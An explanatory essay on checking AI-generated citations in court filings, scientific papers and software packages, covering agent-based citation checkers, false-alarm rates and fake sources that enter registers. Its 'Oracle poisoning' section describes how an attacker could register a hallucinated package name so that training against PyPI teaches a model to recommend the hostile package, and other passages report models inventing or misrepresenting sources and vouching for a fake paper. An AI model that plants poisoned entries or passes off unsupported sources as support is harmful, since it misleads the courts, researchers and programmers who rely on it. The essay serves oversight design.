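If two lawyers disagree about whether a case exists, one of them can usually settle the matter by producing it. No register lists which claims a source supports. To check a claim, someone has to get the text, find the relevant passage, understand it and decide whether the claim goes further than the passage does. Careful readers can disagree about that last step. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, graded answers from legal research tools by hand, then had another expert regrade 48 of them without seeing the first verdicts. The two verdicts agreed 85.4% of the time.

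### A test with five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a test that covers both whether a source exists and what it says. They took 1,000 short excerpts from 245 appeal briefs and planted errors in half of the excerpts. All the briefs date from before 2022, so chatbots are unlikely to have written them. Another 300 items are statements of what a case decided, which language models wrote for an earlier study. Together the 1,300 items contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which have an error.

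The checkers were language model agents that could look up citations in CourtListener, search the text of a decision and search the web. They kept a running record of what they had confirmed, and each had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The table shows the share of planted errors that four of them found in the 390 items set aside for testing. The last row shows precision, the share of flagged passages that contained an error.

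| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 58.1% |
| Name and number belong to different cases | 100.0% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 49.1% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| False quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
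| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found every invented and every mismatched citation, but the invented ones were easy to spot because the researchers used reporters that don't exist. One was "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", although the California Reporter has no fourth series. A checker that knows the names of the real reporters can catch such a fake without searching. ChatGPT's *Varghese*, by contrast, had the volume and page number of a real decision.

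The mismatched citations were a fairer test. One pairs the name *Boone v. Vinson* with the volume and page of *Cinel v. Connick*. Both parts look normal, so the checker has to look up the volume and page and compare the case names. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of these.

### Why wrong page numbers were the hardest

All four checkers did worst on wrong page numbers, although checking a page number takes no legal skill. They did better even on misrepresented holdings, which are further from simple nonexistence. The page numbers in printed reporters often come from commercial publishers, and free copies of a decision may not include them. About a fifth of the decisions that the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. A lawyer with Westlaw would probably find page numbers among the easier things to check.

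False quotations were easy for GPT-5 to detect for a related reason. The researchers had replaced one or two words with synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs", for example, to "resides within those exclusions". An agent can search the decision for the exact words. If it has the whole text and the words aren't there, the quotation is false, just as a package doesn't exist if its name isn't in the registry.

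A check is easy, then, when there is a complete list or text to search and an exact comparison can answer the question. Whether a source exists is one such question. Whether a journal has retracted a paper is another, since Retraction Watch keeps a database of more than 60,000 retractions. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) points out that authors don't routinely look up their references there, even though software could do it for them.

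An exact comparison can't show whether a decision supports a legal point. GPT-5 still found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but this part of the test favoured checkers that tend to flag statements, because only 42 of the 300 statements written by language models were correct. A checker that flagged all 300 without reading them would have been right 86% of the time.

GPT-5 was thorough, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. About three quarters of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. The flags did not specify the type of error, so the researchers could not calculate precision for each type. About a quarter of the citations in the test had an error, far more than in an ordinary brief from a careful lawyer, so precision in everyday use would probably be lower.

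Failed searches also take many steps, because an agent can stop when it finds a case but has no obvious point at which to give up when it doesn't. GPT-5 took 15 steps on average for excerpts that typically contained two citations. In 40% of the excerpts it repeated a lookup, mainly after reaching a dead end, and in 30% it ran out of steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

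Some apparent false alarms turned out to be real mistakes that people had made long before chatbots. One brief cited "587 U.S. 460" instead of 567, and another misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* as *Plyer*. Such slips are harmless if a reader can guess what the lawyer meant, but one wrong digit can make a real case look invented.

### False alarms in the three fields

The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%. Gemini evidently treated a case's absence from one database as proof that the case was fake.

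GPT-5 more often checked other sources. When CourtListener had no entry for "2006 WL 644442", the Westlaw number of *Walters v. Benedict College*, the agent searched the web and found a court document that cited the same case and number. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the decision itself instead of its Westlaw number. This avoids many false alarms but doesn't confirm that the number is right.

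In software, checking a complete register can still produce false alarms if the checker looks up the wrong name. The first versions of Churilov's study listed Python package names that all five models had supposedly invented. Of the 121 names in the stored data, 26 came only from correct import statements. Those statements used the name of a module, as "import cv2" does, and Churilov had looked it up as if it were the name of a package.

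The earlier versions also compared the names with package lists that were older than the experiment, so some existing packages counted as invented. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrected study reduced the invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the difference, 189 were correct module names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The rates fell by about a fifth for every model.

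Churilov's corrected method is a good way to establish that something does not exist. A program searched each registry for every name in two ways, then repeated both searches at least 12 hours later. It counted a name as absent only if all four searches returned "not found". If the results disagreed or there was a technical failure, it marked the name "unknown". Churilov also compared the date each package first appeared with the time of the model's answer, since someone might have registered the name afterwards.

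Checking references in scientific papers is harder because the registers are incomplete. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four other programs on the same references, 71 good and 33 bad. Each program wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the bad references, whereas RefChecker missed only one. The program that wrongly flagged 53 was designed for papers in the format of one language-technology conference, so it may have done badly partly because the test documents looked different.

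Some of these errors arise when a program extracts references incorrectly from a PDF, and others come from gaps in the databases. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) notes that software can check a paper's references for a few cents, but that a poorly indexed real reference can get the same score as an invented one. Authors who cite a lot of regional or historical work will therefore see more false alarms than equally careful authors who cite recent papers from large journals.

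### Why most alarms can be false

Even a checker that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose somebody runs 10,000 references through the steps that Zhao and colleagues used in their audit of scientific papers. About 490 titles fail the first search. A language model then removes references that don't seem to be academic works, such as websites, which leaves 233. Some of the rest have garbled titles. After the software extracts the titles again and repeats the search, 154 are still unmatched.

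On arXiv in August 2025, about 39 in every 10,000 references were invented. If all 39 remain unmatched at each stage, they make up 8% of the first 490 unmatched references, 17% of the 233 and 25% of the 154 left after three rounds of work, so three out of four references in that last group would be real.

These numbers are only an illustration, because the match rates cover four collections of papers over more than five years, while the figure of 39 is an estimate for one collection in one month. Zhao and colleagues also searched Google Scholar as a last step, which would find more of the real references.

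How often a checker's alarms are right depends on how common fakes are among the references it checks. Suppose a program catches every fake and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Among 10,000 references from arXiv papers, it would flag the 39 fakes and about 100 real works, so only 28% of its alarms would be right. Among 10,000 references from an old chatbot that invented a quarter of them, it would flag 2,500 fakes and 75 real works, so 97% of its alarms would be right. An editor who checks finished papers is closer to the first case, and an author who checks a chatbot's suggestions straight away is closer to the second.

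Xu and colleagues' program searched several databases and then the web for 2.2 million references from real papers, and flagged only 2,530 of them, about one in a thousand. When people checked the flagged references, they found that only 739, or 29%, were invalid. A flag is therefore a good reason to check a reference again, but far from enough to reject a paper.

### Real cases that do not support the claim

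A perfect existence check would leave a large part of the legal problem unsolved. In Charlotin's database, 933 court matters, or 42% of the total, involve a misrepresented authority. Some of these filings also contained invented cases, so we can't tell from this figure how many would have fully passed an existence check.

Research tools that search a case-law database can cite real cases that don't support their claims more often than they invent cases. Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 legal questions to three such tools between March and May 2024. They had published the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research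 on 33%.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the decision on segregated schools, would meet that standard.

Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In a case about the online game Second Life, it attributed the game company's promise about players' property to the court. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. All of these cases exist, so a lawyer who only looked them up by name would have found nothing wrong.

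The percentages include false answers that didn't misuse a source, and the tools have changed since the test. LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterward. But the problem has not gone away. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Choosing the closest case

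In Demir's own experiment, the text-generating models still chose a holding 38% to 86% of the time when the right one was missing, which suggests why a model might misuse a real case.

In one example, a court had discussed whether it should invent a remedy that looked better in hindsight. All six text-generating models chose a similarly worded holding from an unrelated case, about remedies that a litigant had pursued too late. If a lawyer had cited that case in a brief, an existence check would have confirmed that the case exists.

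A second model can help with this kind of error. Demir tried accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers only when a much cheaper model, pplx-decider, chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right answer was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

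That trade is good if a wrong citation is enough worse than an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no estimate of this for legal work. A wrong citation can lead to a sanction, while an unnecessary review takes a lawyer a little time, so most lawyers should probably accept several unnecessary reviews to avoid one wrong citation. The halved rate is still nearly one in ten, in a test Demir deliberately made hard. In real research, the right case might also be missing for other reasons, such as a later court having overruled it.

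### Real papers that do not support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved questions in biomedical research, provides the best recent figures on misrepresented papers. Three models answered the questions and cited 4,649 sources that existed. Of these, 37.4% supported the claim they were cited for, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% were the wrong paper. Most of the citations came from DeepSeek-V4, which cited the wrong paper 13.1% of the time.

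These verdicts show how hard it is to measure whether a source supports a claim. The 15.9% came from one language model acting as judge, and a second judge's figure was 10.6%. The large middle group is also hard to interpret, because "partly" could mean that the claim left out a minor qualification or that it exaggerated the result. Checking whether a paper exists requires no such category. The questions also had no known answers, so the models may have had to stretch the available papers further than they would for a settled topic.

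*OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between whether an answer cited the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer had a sound basis. A reader who judges an answer by its general quality would therefore get little warning of a wrong citation.

Researchers misused sources long before they had chatbots. *sciwrite-lint* describes decades of research that found scientists often cite sources to persuade readers or as shorthand for an idea, sometimes without having read them. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that researchers copied a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers' reference lists without consulting the originals. In their own survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

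*OpenBioRQ* did not ask scientists to answer the same questions, so it doesn't show whether models misrepresent papers more often than people do, though models can do it faster. A person who cites an unread paper has usually seen someone else cite it for a similar point, whereas a model can attach a real paper to a claim that nobody has linked to it.

Zhao and colleagues consider misrepresented sources more common and harder to detect than invented ones. They call citation checking one of the easiest problems in detecting hallucinations, because each reference is a separate item and databases to check it against already exist. No comparable index exists for a factual claim in a doctor's note or a government memo.

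### Bug reports that somebody has to judge

In software, a reader can check a package's name in a registry, but many claims about code have no registry. For example, the small security team of curl, an open-source data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, has received a flood of reports of exploitable flaws in particular pieces of its code. Until January 2026, the project paid between $500 and $10,000 for each real vulnerability, depending on severity.

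Chatbots made these reports easy to write. In a talk covered by LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said the share of reports that described a real security flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 concerned a function that did not exist in curl. The team could disprove it by searching curl's code, which contains every curl function, but most false reports are harder to disprove.

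ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that the curl team received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026. Some identified real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and the team took quite a while to determine that. Stenberg stopped the bounty payments at the end of the month.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that careless AI reports have not been a problem since March, although almost every report now involves AI. The team confirms 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. But reports arrive at twice the 2025 rate, so the number that turn out not to be vulnerabilities has also risen.

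These better reports take more judgement to assess. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, the curl team received seven in a week and confirmed one. Many of the others describe what Stenberg calls "just bugs", and several recent ones stemmed from unclear documentation. To tell a bug from a vulnerability, someone has to work out what an attacker could do with the flaw and what curl promises its users, and two experienced programmers might reasonably disagree.

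A working attack can settle part of the question, just as finding a case settles whether it exists. If the reporter's code breaks into curl, the flaw is real. If the code fails, the team still has to consider whether a different attack would work, and there is no complete list of attacks to search. The report's confidence doesn't help much either. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg on an AI report from May 2026 that listed five vulnerabilities in curl as "confirmed", a label he doubted.

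By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that the reports were long, detailed and better than ever, and that he was working more than he ever had. One search is enough to dismiss a report about an invented function, but an expert can need hours to check a plausible report about a real one, even if it turns out to be wrong.

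## Can invented sources get into the registers used to check them?

An existence check can give the wrong answer when its register is missing real sources, which then look invented. A register can also list an invented source, and then everyone who looks it up finds it. This has happened in law, science and software, and the false entries have been much easier to remove from some registers than from others.

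### *Varghese* in Westlaw and Lexis

When Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, he attached to his ruling a copy of *Varghese*, the opinion ChatGPT had made up, with the watermark "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". The watermark was easy to see in the court's PDF, but Westlaw and Lexis load the text of new rulings into their own databases. According to UNC Law Library, both services at first loaded the whole fake opinion and added live links to its citations, including citations to other fake cases.

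Seven weeks earlier, Castel had reported that neither service had the case. Now both had its full text, but as part of *Mata* rather than as a separate decision.

Both companies fixed this within a few days by replacing the text with a picture of the fake opinion and adding disclaimers. Readers can still see what ChatGPT wrote, but the picture has no links.

Courts have since discussed many other invented cases by name in their decisions, so both services now put a warning at the top of those decisions. Westlaw adds an editor's note, usually within a day or two, describing the citations as "unverified" and "likely generated by AI tools". In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new notice with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it.

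The invented citations stay in the text of the decision, but neither service intends to link them to anything. An invented case often has the volume and page number of a real one, as *Varghese* did, and both services have occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision. Such a link could make the fake look genuine to anyone who didn't compare the names.

On 5 June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried a warning. Charlotin's database had 1,058 US entries at the start of that month. The services may lack some of those decisions or classify them differently, so the difference isn't a count of missing warnings.

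The warnings also depend on somebody noticing the fake. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia divorce case, the trial judge relied on two invented cases without realising it. An editor who loaded an order like that would have no reason to mark it until a party or a higher court pointed out the fakes.

*Varghese* has caused little harm since. Other courts have cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only the Fifth Circuit has cited *Varghese*, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, as an example of the danger. UNC Law Library counts this as a sign of success. It is, but *Varghese* is probably the most famous fake case in American law, and an obscure one would be harder to recognize.

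### Papers that exist only in reference lists

An invented paper can get into Google Scholar without anyone deciding to add it. Google Scholar tries to match every reference in the papers it covers with a work it already lists. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when nothing matches, it can create an entry from the reference alone and label it a citation. The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it has a title, often authors and a year, and a count of the papers that cite it.

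There is a good reason to include these entries, since many real works, such as books that exist only in print, are not online. But Google Scholar has only the reference, so it can't distinguish an unscanned book from a work that a chatbot invented.

Zhao and colleagues audited 2.5 million papers and found that the share of references leading only to entries or mentions of this kind has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of these works must be real, as was true before chatbots, but that doesn't explain the sudden rise.

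Such an entry can help a fake pass a later check, including the audit's own. According to the supplement by Zhao and colleagues, they counted a reference missing from the other indexes as real if Google Scholar had a citation entry for it with at least three citations, or if its exact title appeared in at least three records. They required three because a single mention might come from the paper they were checking, which would make the fake citation evidence for itself.

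Suppose a chatbot invents a paper and one author cites it. The audit would catch the reference. If two more authors cite the same paper and Google Scholar indexes all three articles, the reference passes in all of them, including the first. The more often people copy a fake, the less likely the audit is to count it. Raising the citation threshold would catch more fakes but would also reject more obscure real works. Zhao and colleagues got similar trends with a threshold of two, so this probably hasn't distorted their results much yet.

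People who check references by hand may well ask for fewer than three citations. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly take their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

People can also buy citations. Richardson (2025) found an advertisement for a $300 package of Google Scholar citations. One apparent client's citation count went from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024, and many of the citing papers had reached Google Scholar through an online literature aggregator. The cited papers were real, but the same method would presumably work for an invented one.

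### One invented paper with 43 citations

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who also edits a journal, was handling a submission that cited an article under his name that he had never written. "Education governance and datafication" had supposedly appeared in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. Williamson had published in that journal and often wrote about those subjects.

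*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) quotes a blog post in which Williamson describes searching for the title. The first result had the same title but a different journal and year. It also listed a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, who is a real co-author of Williamson's. He then searched Google Scholar and found that the paper had spread much further.

Tay looked at the Google Scholar entry for the version with both authors, which had 43 citations. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find the paper. It replied confidently that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post about it by the supposed authors.

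This is good evidence that an invented paper can collect an entry, dozens of citations and a chatbot's endorsement, but weaker evidence that the entry caused the citations. Some authors may have copied the reference from Google Scholar or from each other, but models could also have invented it repeatedly. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this reference. The study argues that such fakes are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The changing journals and years fit repeated invention, since someone who copies a reference normally copies the details too.

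The first error may not have come from a chatbot. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although Tay notes that they appeared in very poor outlets and the dates may be wrong.

A second example probably has nothing to do with AI. Xu and colleagues found a 2024 security paper that cited a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips from their heat. The article appears in Google Scholar only as a citation entry, and the journal's archive doesn't contain it. Because the same group of researchers keeps citing it, Xu and colleagues suspect that it could be an internal document, but outsiders can't verify this.

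### Names that somebody registers

Repeated citation doesn't make an invented paper real, but once somebody registers an invented package name, the package exists and the registry correctly lists it.

An accident helped Churilov measure how often this happens. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI and Socket the list of names that all five models had invented. The next day, the list ended up in the study's public repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November. If publishing invented names attracts people who want to register them, the names on the list should have been registered faster than the study's other names, which nobody had published.

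Churilov wrote down the comparison and the statistical test before looking up any of the names. This practice, called preregistration, stops researchers from trying several comparisons and reporting only the most striking one. The plan was in a private repository, however, so readers can't verify its date. The fairest comparison was between the published names and unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. After matching the two groups by name length and how often models produced the names, Churilov found that people had registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones.

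Across the whole study, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. The rate was about the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

The leak had no detectable effect, but the experiment could have detected only a very large one. It had a good chance of detecting a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. If the leak had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, there would have been about a one in six chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names. Few people may have seen the list, too. Churilov knows of 20 downloads from an open archive and one public copy of the repository. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers can safely publish such lists.

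The experiment also doesn't show that models caused the 25 registrations. Many invented names are close to real ones, and people register sensible names all the time. To distinguish a model's influence from coincidence, somebody would have to track how often people register equally plausible names that no model had suggested.

One of the 25 was the npm package that contained malware. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files of the remaining 22, so they may or may not include more malware.

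A registry lookup six months later would still have exposed about 99% of the invented names. That figure is reassuring for an invented name picked at random, but less so for the few names that models repeat most.

### Who can add an entry, and who removes it

| | Westlaw and Lexis | Google Scholar | PyPI and npm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add an invented source? | A judge who quotes or attaches it in a ruling | Any author whose paper Google Scholar indexes | Anyone with an email address |
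| Who can remove it? | The company's editors | Google | The registry's staff, if the package breaks the rules |
| How fast? | Within days for *Varghese* | Unknown | Under about six months for the malicious package in Churilov's study |

Fewer people can add a false entry in law than in science or software, and companies that charge for accurate case law have an obvious reason to correct one. Castel's appendix quickly became famous, so the speed of that correction may not be typical.

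In science, the first person to notice an invented citation may be someone it names as an author, as Guillaume Cabanac was in the case that Naddaf and Quill reported. But a correction in one journal doesn't change the other papers that cite the fake, and Google Scholar can still create an entry from those. Tay suggests that Google add warnings to citation entries. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar apparently avoid the problem by not creating such entries.

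Software registries, by contrast, can delete a package completely, but they have no reason to do so just because a model once invented its name. If the package is harmless, it is as legitimate as any other.

### Oracle poisoning

A false entry can do more damage if developers use the register to train a model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method for training models to stop inventing packages, which works roughly like this:

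1. The model answers programming questions, and a program looks up every package it names in PyPI.
2. Training makes the names that PyPI lists more likely and the missing ones less likely. It keeps the rest of the model's writing close to what it was.
3. The program rewrites the questions that produced invented names, so that the model doesn't just memorise a few corrections, and the process starts again.

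On questions the models had not seen, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. But the larger model lost about four points on coding tests.

In one example, before training, a model recommended two invented packages, wsgi and asgi, when asked for help with a web framework. Training then lowered the probability of each to almost zero and made the model nearly certain to recommend uvicorn, a real package.

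In this method PyPI is the oracle, the source treated as correct during training. If an attacker had registered asgi the week before, the program would have found it in PyPI, and the training would have made the model recommend the attacker's package more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. Nobody would get an error message, since nothing in the process distinguishes an attacker's registration from a legitimate one.

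They describe this as a limitation of their method and did not try the attack. Churilov's results suggest that invented names would seldom get into a register by accident, since people registered only about 1% of them in six months. An attacker could still register a few names that models often repeat.

A hostile package can also get past a filter such as PackMonitor, but only until the registry deletes the package and somebody updates the filter's list. A model that had learned the package's name in training would probably keep recommending it until somebody retrained the model. Spracklen and colleagues see it as an advantage that the effects of their training last without further checks, but the effects of training on a hostile package's name would last too.

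The proposed remedy is to audit a saved copy of the registry for hostile registrations and train on that copy. The audit may be less work than it sounds, because training uses only the package names the model writes, not all of PyPI. Recently registered names are the obvious ones to examine first, though old packages can be malicious too.

Research tools that answer from a fixed collection of papers have a similar weakness. Tay describes a design in which the model cites a document by writing only its identifier. A separate program confirms that the identifier exists and replaces it with the stored reference, so the model can't invent a reference. But if the collection contained an entry for "Education governance and datafication", the program would insert it like any other.

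It is less clear whether models learn to repeat the fake references in published papers. Zhao and colleagues worry that they do, because developers often train models on the same freely available papers. Tay doubts it, since any one fake reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, but he has seen no study that tests the question. He suggests checking whether models produce well-known old phantom references more often than expected. Elsevier's sample reference would be a good one to start with, because it had hundreds of citations before ChatGPT.

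## What do the three fields show about designing oversight of AI output?

| | Court filings | Scientific papers | Software packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the check happen? | Usually after filing | Seldom before publication, though some conferences now check | When somebody installs the package |
| Who does it? | The opposing lawyer, the judge or the judge's staff | Unpaid reviewers, or a conference's software and chairs | The install tool |
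| What does the checker gain? | A weaker opponent and sometimes legal fees | Almost nothing | The tool needs no reward, and its user gets working code |
| Who pays for an error? | The opponent and the court, then perhaps the filer | Readers, and authors if somebody notices | Usually the programmer who trusted the model |
| How complete is the register? | Nearly complete for subscribers, with gaps in the free version | Incomplete | Complete, but almost anyone can add to it |
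| What share of invented citations gets through? | Not measured | 78.8% past arXiv's moderators, 85.3% from preprint to journal | None while the name is unregistered, not measured after that |

The fields differ in too many ways for the table to prove that any one row explains the last row. But the install tool stops every unregistered package name, even though nobody fines programmers for using one. It can do this because a program won't run without its packages, whereas a brief or a paper reads the same whether or not its sources exist. Courts and journals could add a similar check by looking up every citation before they accept a document.

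### Checking at the door

Checking citations at submission leaves corrections to the person who can most easily make them, before anyone else has spent time on the document. For American courts, much of the software already exists. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags any it can't find. A court could run it whenever somebody uploads a brief.

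False alarms are the main problem with checking citations against a free register such as CourtListener, which had no match for about one in ten citations from old federal appeal briefs. If gaps were spread evenly, 88% of briefs with 20 real citations would get at least one warning. Lawyers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Someone without a lawyer might delete a real case that helped them, or miss a deadline if the court refused the filing. Until the register improves, the check should warn people but still let them file.

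A court or conference could also keep a record of the first check's result, so that careless authors couldn't remove fake citations undetected. Some authors would then check their citations privately before submitting, which is what the institution wants.

### Who should run it?

An opponent in a lawsuit has good reason to find invented cases but less reason to find other citation errors, because it reports what helps it win. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, misstated it or taken it from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge started drafting an order about possible sanctions, then waited to see what the other side would file. The other side pointed out one nonexistent quotation. Its lawyers may have noticed the other errors and thought them unimportant.

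A scientific paper has no opposing party to check its citations. A journal could give readers a reason to check by paying them for each confirmed fake, although the curl project's bounties for security flaws attracted many worthless reports. Reports of fake references would at least be easier to judge.

The best argument for automating citation checks is that software doesn't need an incentive to do them. The risk is that people will believe a check has happened when it hasn't. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes nonexistent authorities in eight court filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who had used AI said she thought, incorrectly, that the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself.

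Nobody could make that mistake with pip, because a failed installation produces an error and no package. A citation checker should be just as hard to misread. It could list every citation with a link to the matching record, so that anyone who saw no list would know the check had not run. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) similarly advises lawyers to treat a missing or broken link as a warning sign. The advice is sound, though Clio sells legal AI tools that provide such links.

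### Complete registers and clean ones

Better registers would help automated checks more than anything else on this list. If gaps in the registers affected one citation in a thousand instead of one in ten, only about 2% of briefs with 20 real citations would get a false warning. A court could then reasonably ask the filer to explain each warning.

The register needs the full text of opinions, with page numbers, in a form that software can read. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that checking pages, quotations and holdings requires access to the opinions, so a free list of case names wouldn't be enough.

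Hicks says the Free Law Project will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states, which matters because most American lawsuits are in state courts. The project is also building a free citator, a tool that shows whether a later court has overturned or weakened a decision. More than 80 volunteer legal experts helped create the test for it.

Canadian lawyers have a free national database and American firms have Westlaw, but both still file invented cases, so access has not been their obstacle. A machine-readable register would still help because the court can run the lookup itself instead of relying on lawyers to do it.

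Keeping false entries out of an index makes it harder to keep the index complete. If Google Scholar stopped creating entries from reference lists, it would keep out invented papers but also lose some real books. PyPI could review each newcomer's first package, but it would need a lot of staff and would hold up many honest programmers.

A better compromise is to keep the doubtful entries and show where they came from. A bibliographic index could mark a paper that appears only in reference lists, and a package registry could prominently flag a name registered last week. Software that consults the index or registry would need this information too, or it would treat every entry alike. These marks would make the work of honest newcomers look a little suspicious, which seems acceptable if they lead to a closer look but unfair if they lead to automatic rejection.

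### After a failed lookup

If a citation turns out to be invented, the author evidently did not read that source and may not have read the others. Invented citations tend to occur alongside other errors. Of the 50 decisions Charlotin lists from 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented case, and 20 of those 47 also involved a false quotation or misrepresented material. The true overlap is probably larger, since a judge who has found an invented case has little need to read the real ones closely.

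In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found nonexistent citations, nonexistent quotations and misrepresentations of real authority in a single brief. The lawyer admitted that he had used AI to help research and draft the brief and had not confirmed that its authorities were accurate.

Treating every failed lookup this way would waste a lot of time, because most failures have innocent causes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted model-written citations that a program could not confirm. By its estimate, 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the program's matching threshold, and 31% were corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0% resembled nothing in the index. Someone should therefore confirm that the source is missing before investigating the rest of the document.

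The investigation should then concentrate on the sources that exist. Most of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two invented references, so looking up the remaining 40 or so would usually find no more. Ansari guesses from these counts that most of the authors used AI to polish or fill gaps in their citations, while a few relied on it throughout. In either case, an editor would learn more by comparing a few of the real papers with the sentences that cite them.

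### After a successful lookup

Hicks describes two mistakes a brief can contain even when a cited case exists and says what the brief claims. A later court may have overturned the decision, which a citator would show, or the argument may be weak, which only a lawyer who knows the client would notice. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

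People may act as if a source supports a claim because it exists, even if they know that doesn't follow. Clio describes a lawyer checking a brief with 19 citations, who finds the first several accurate and relaxes before reaching the fake one. A row of green ticks could have the same effect on an editor with hundreds of papers to process, and a disclaimer would not give the editor time to read the sources.

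The checker could be more useful if it showed the cited passage instead of a tick. CourtListener's lookup page takes the user to the decision, and a tool with the full text could open it at the cited page. Users could still choose not to read the passage, but they wouldn't have to find it, which is often tedious enough to make people skip the rest of the check. A journal could test the idea by giving half its reviewers ticks and the other half passages, then counting how many planted misrepresentations each group found.

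### Does an existence check push errors out of sight?

A lookup removes invented sources but not misrepresented ones, so misrepresented sources make up more of the remaining errors. That alone is no reason to worry. Suppose 100 briefs contain 60 invented cases and 40 misrepresented ones. If a lookup removes all the invented cases, the share of errors that are hard to spot rises from 40% to 100%, but the courts have 60 fewer errors. The check causes harm only if people or models start replacing invented cases with real ones that don't support the claim, so that there are 50 or 80 misrepresented cases instead of 40.

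Some lawyers have done something close to this after being caught. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases and kept the statements of law. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) describes a similar correction in Delaware. The defendants reported that a brief contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a new version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

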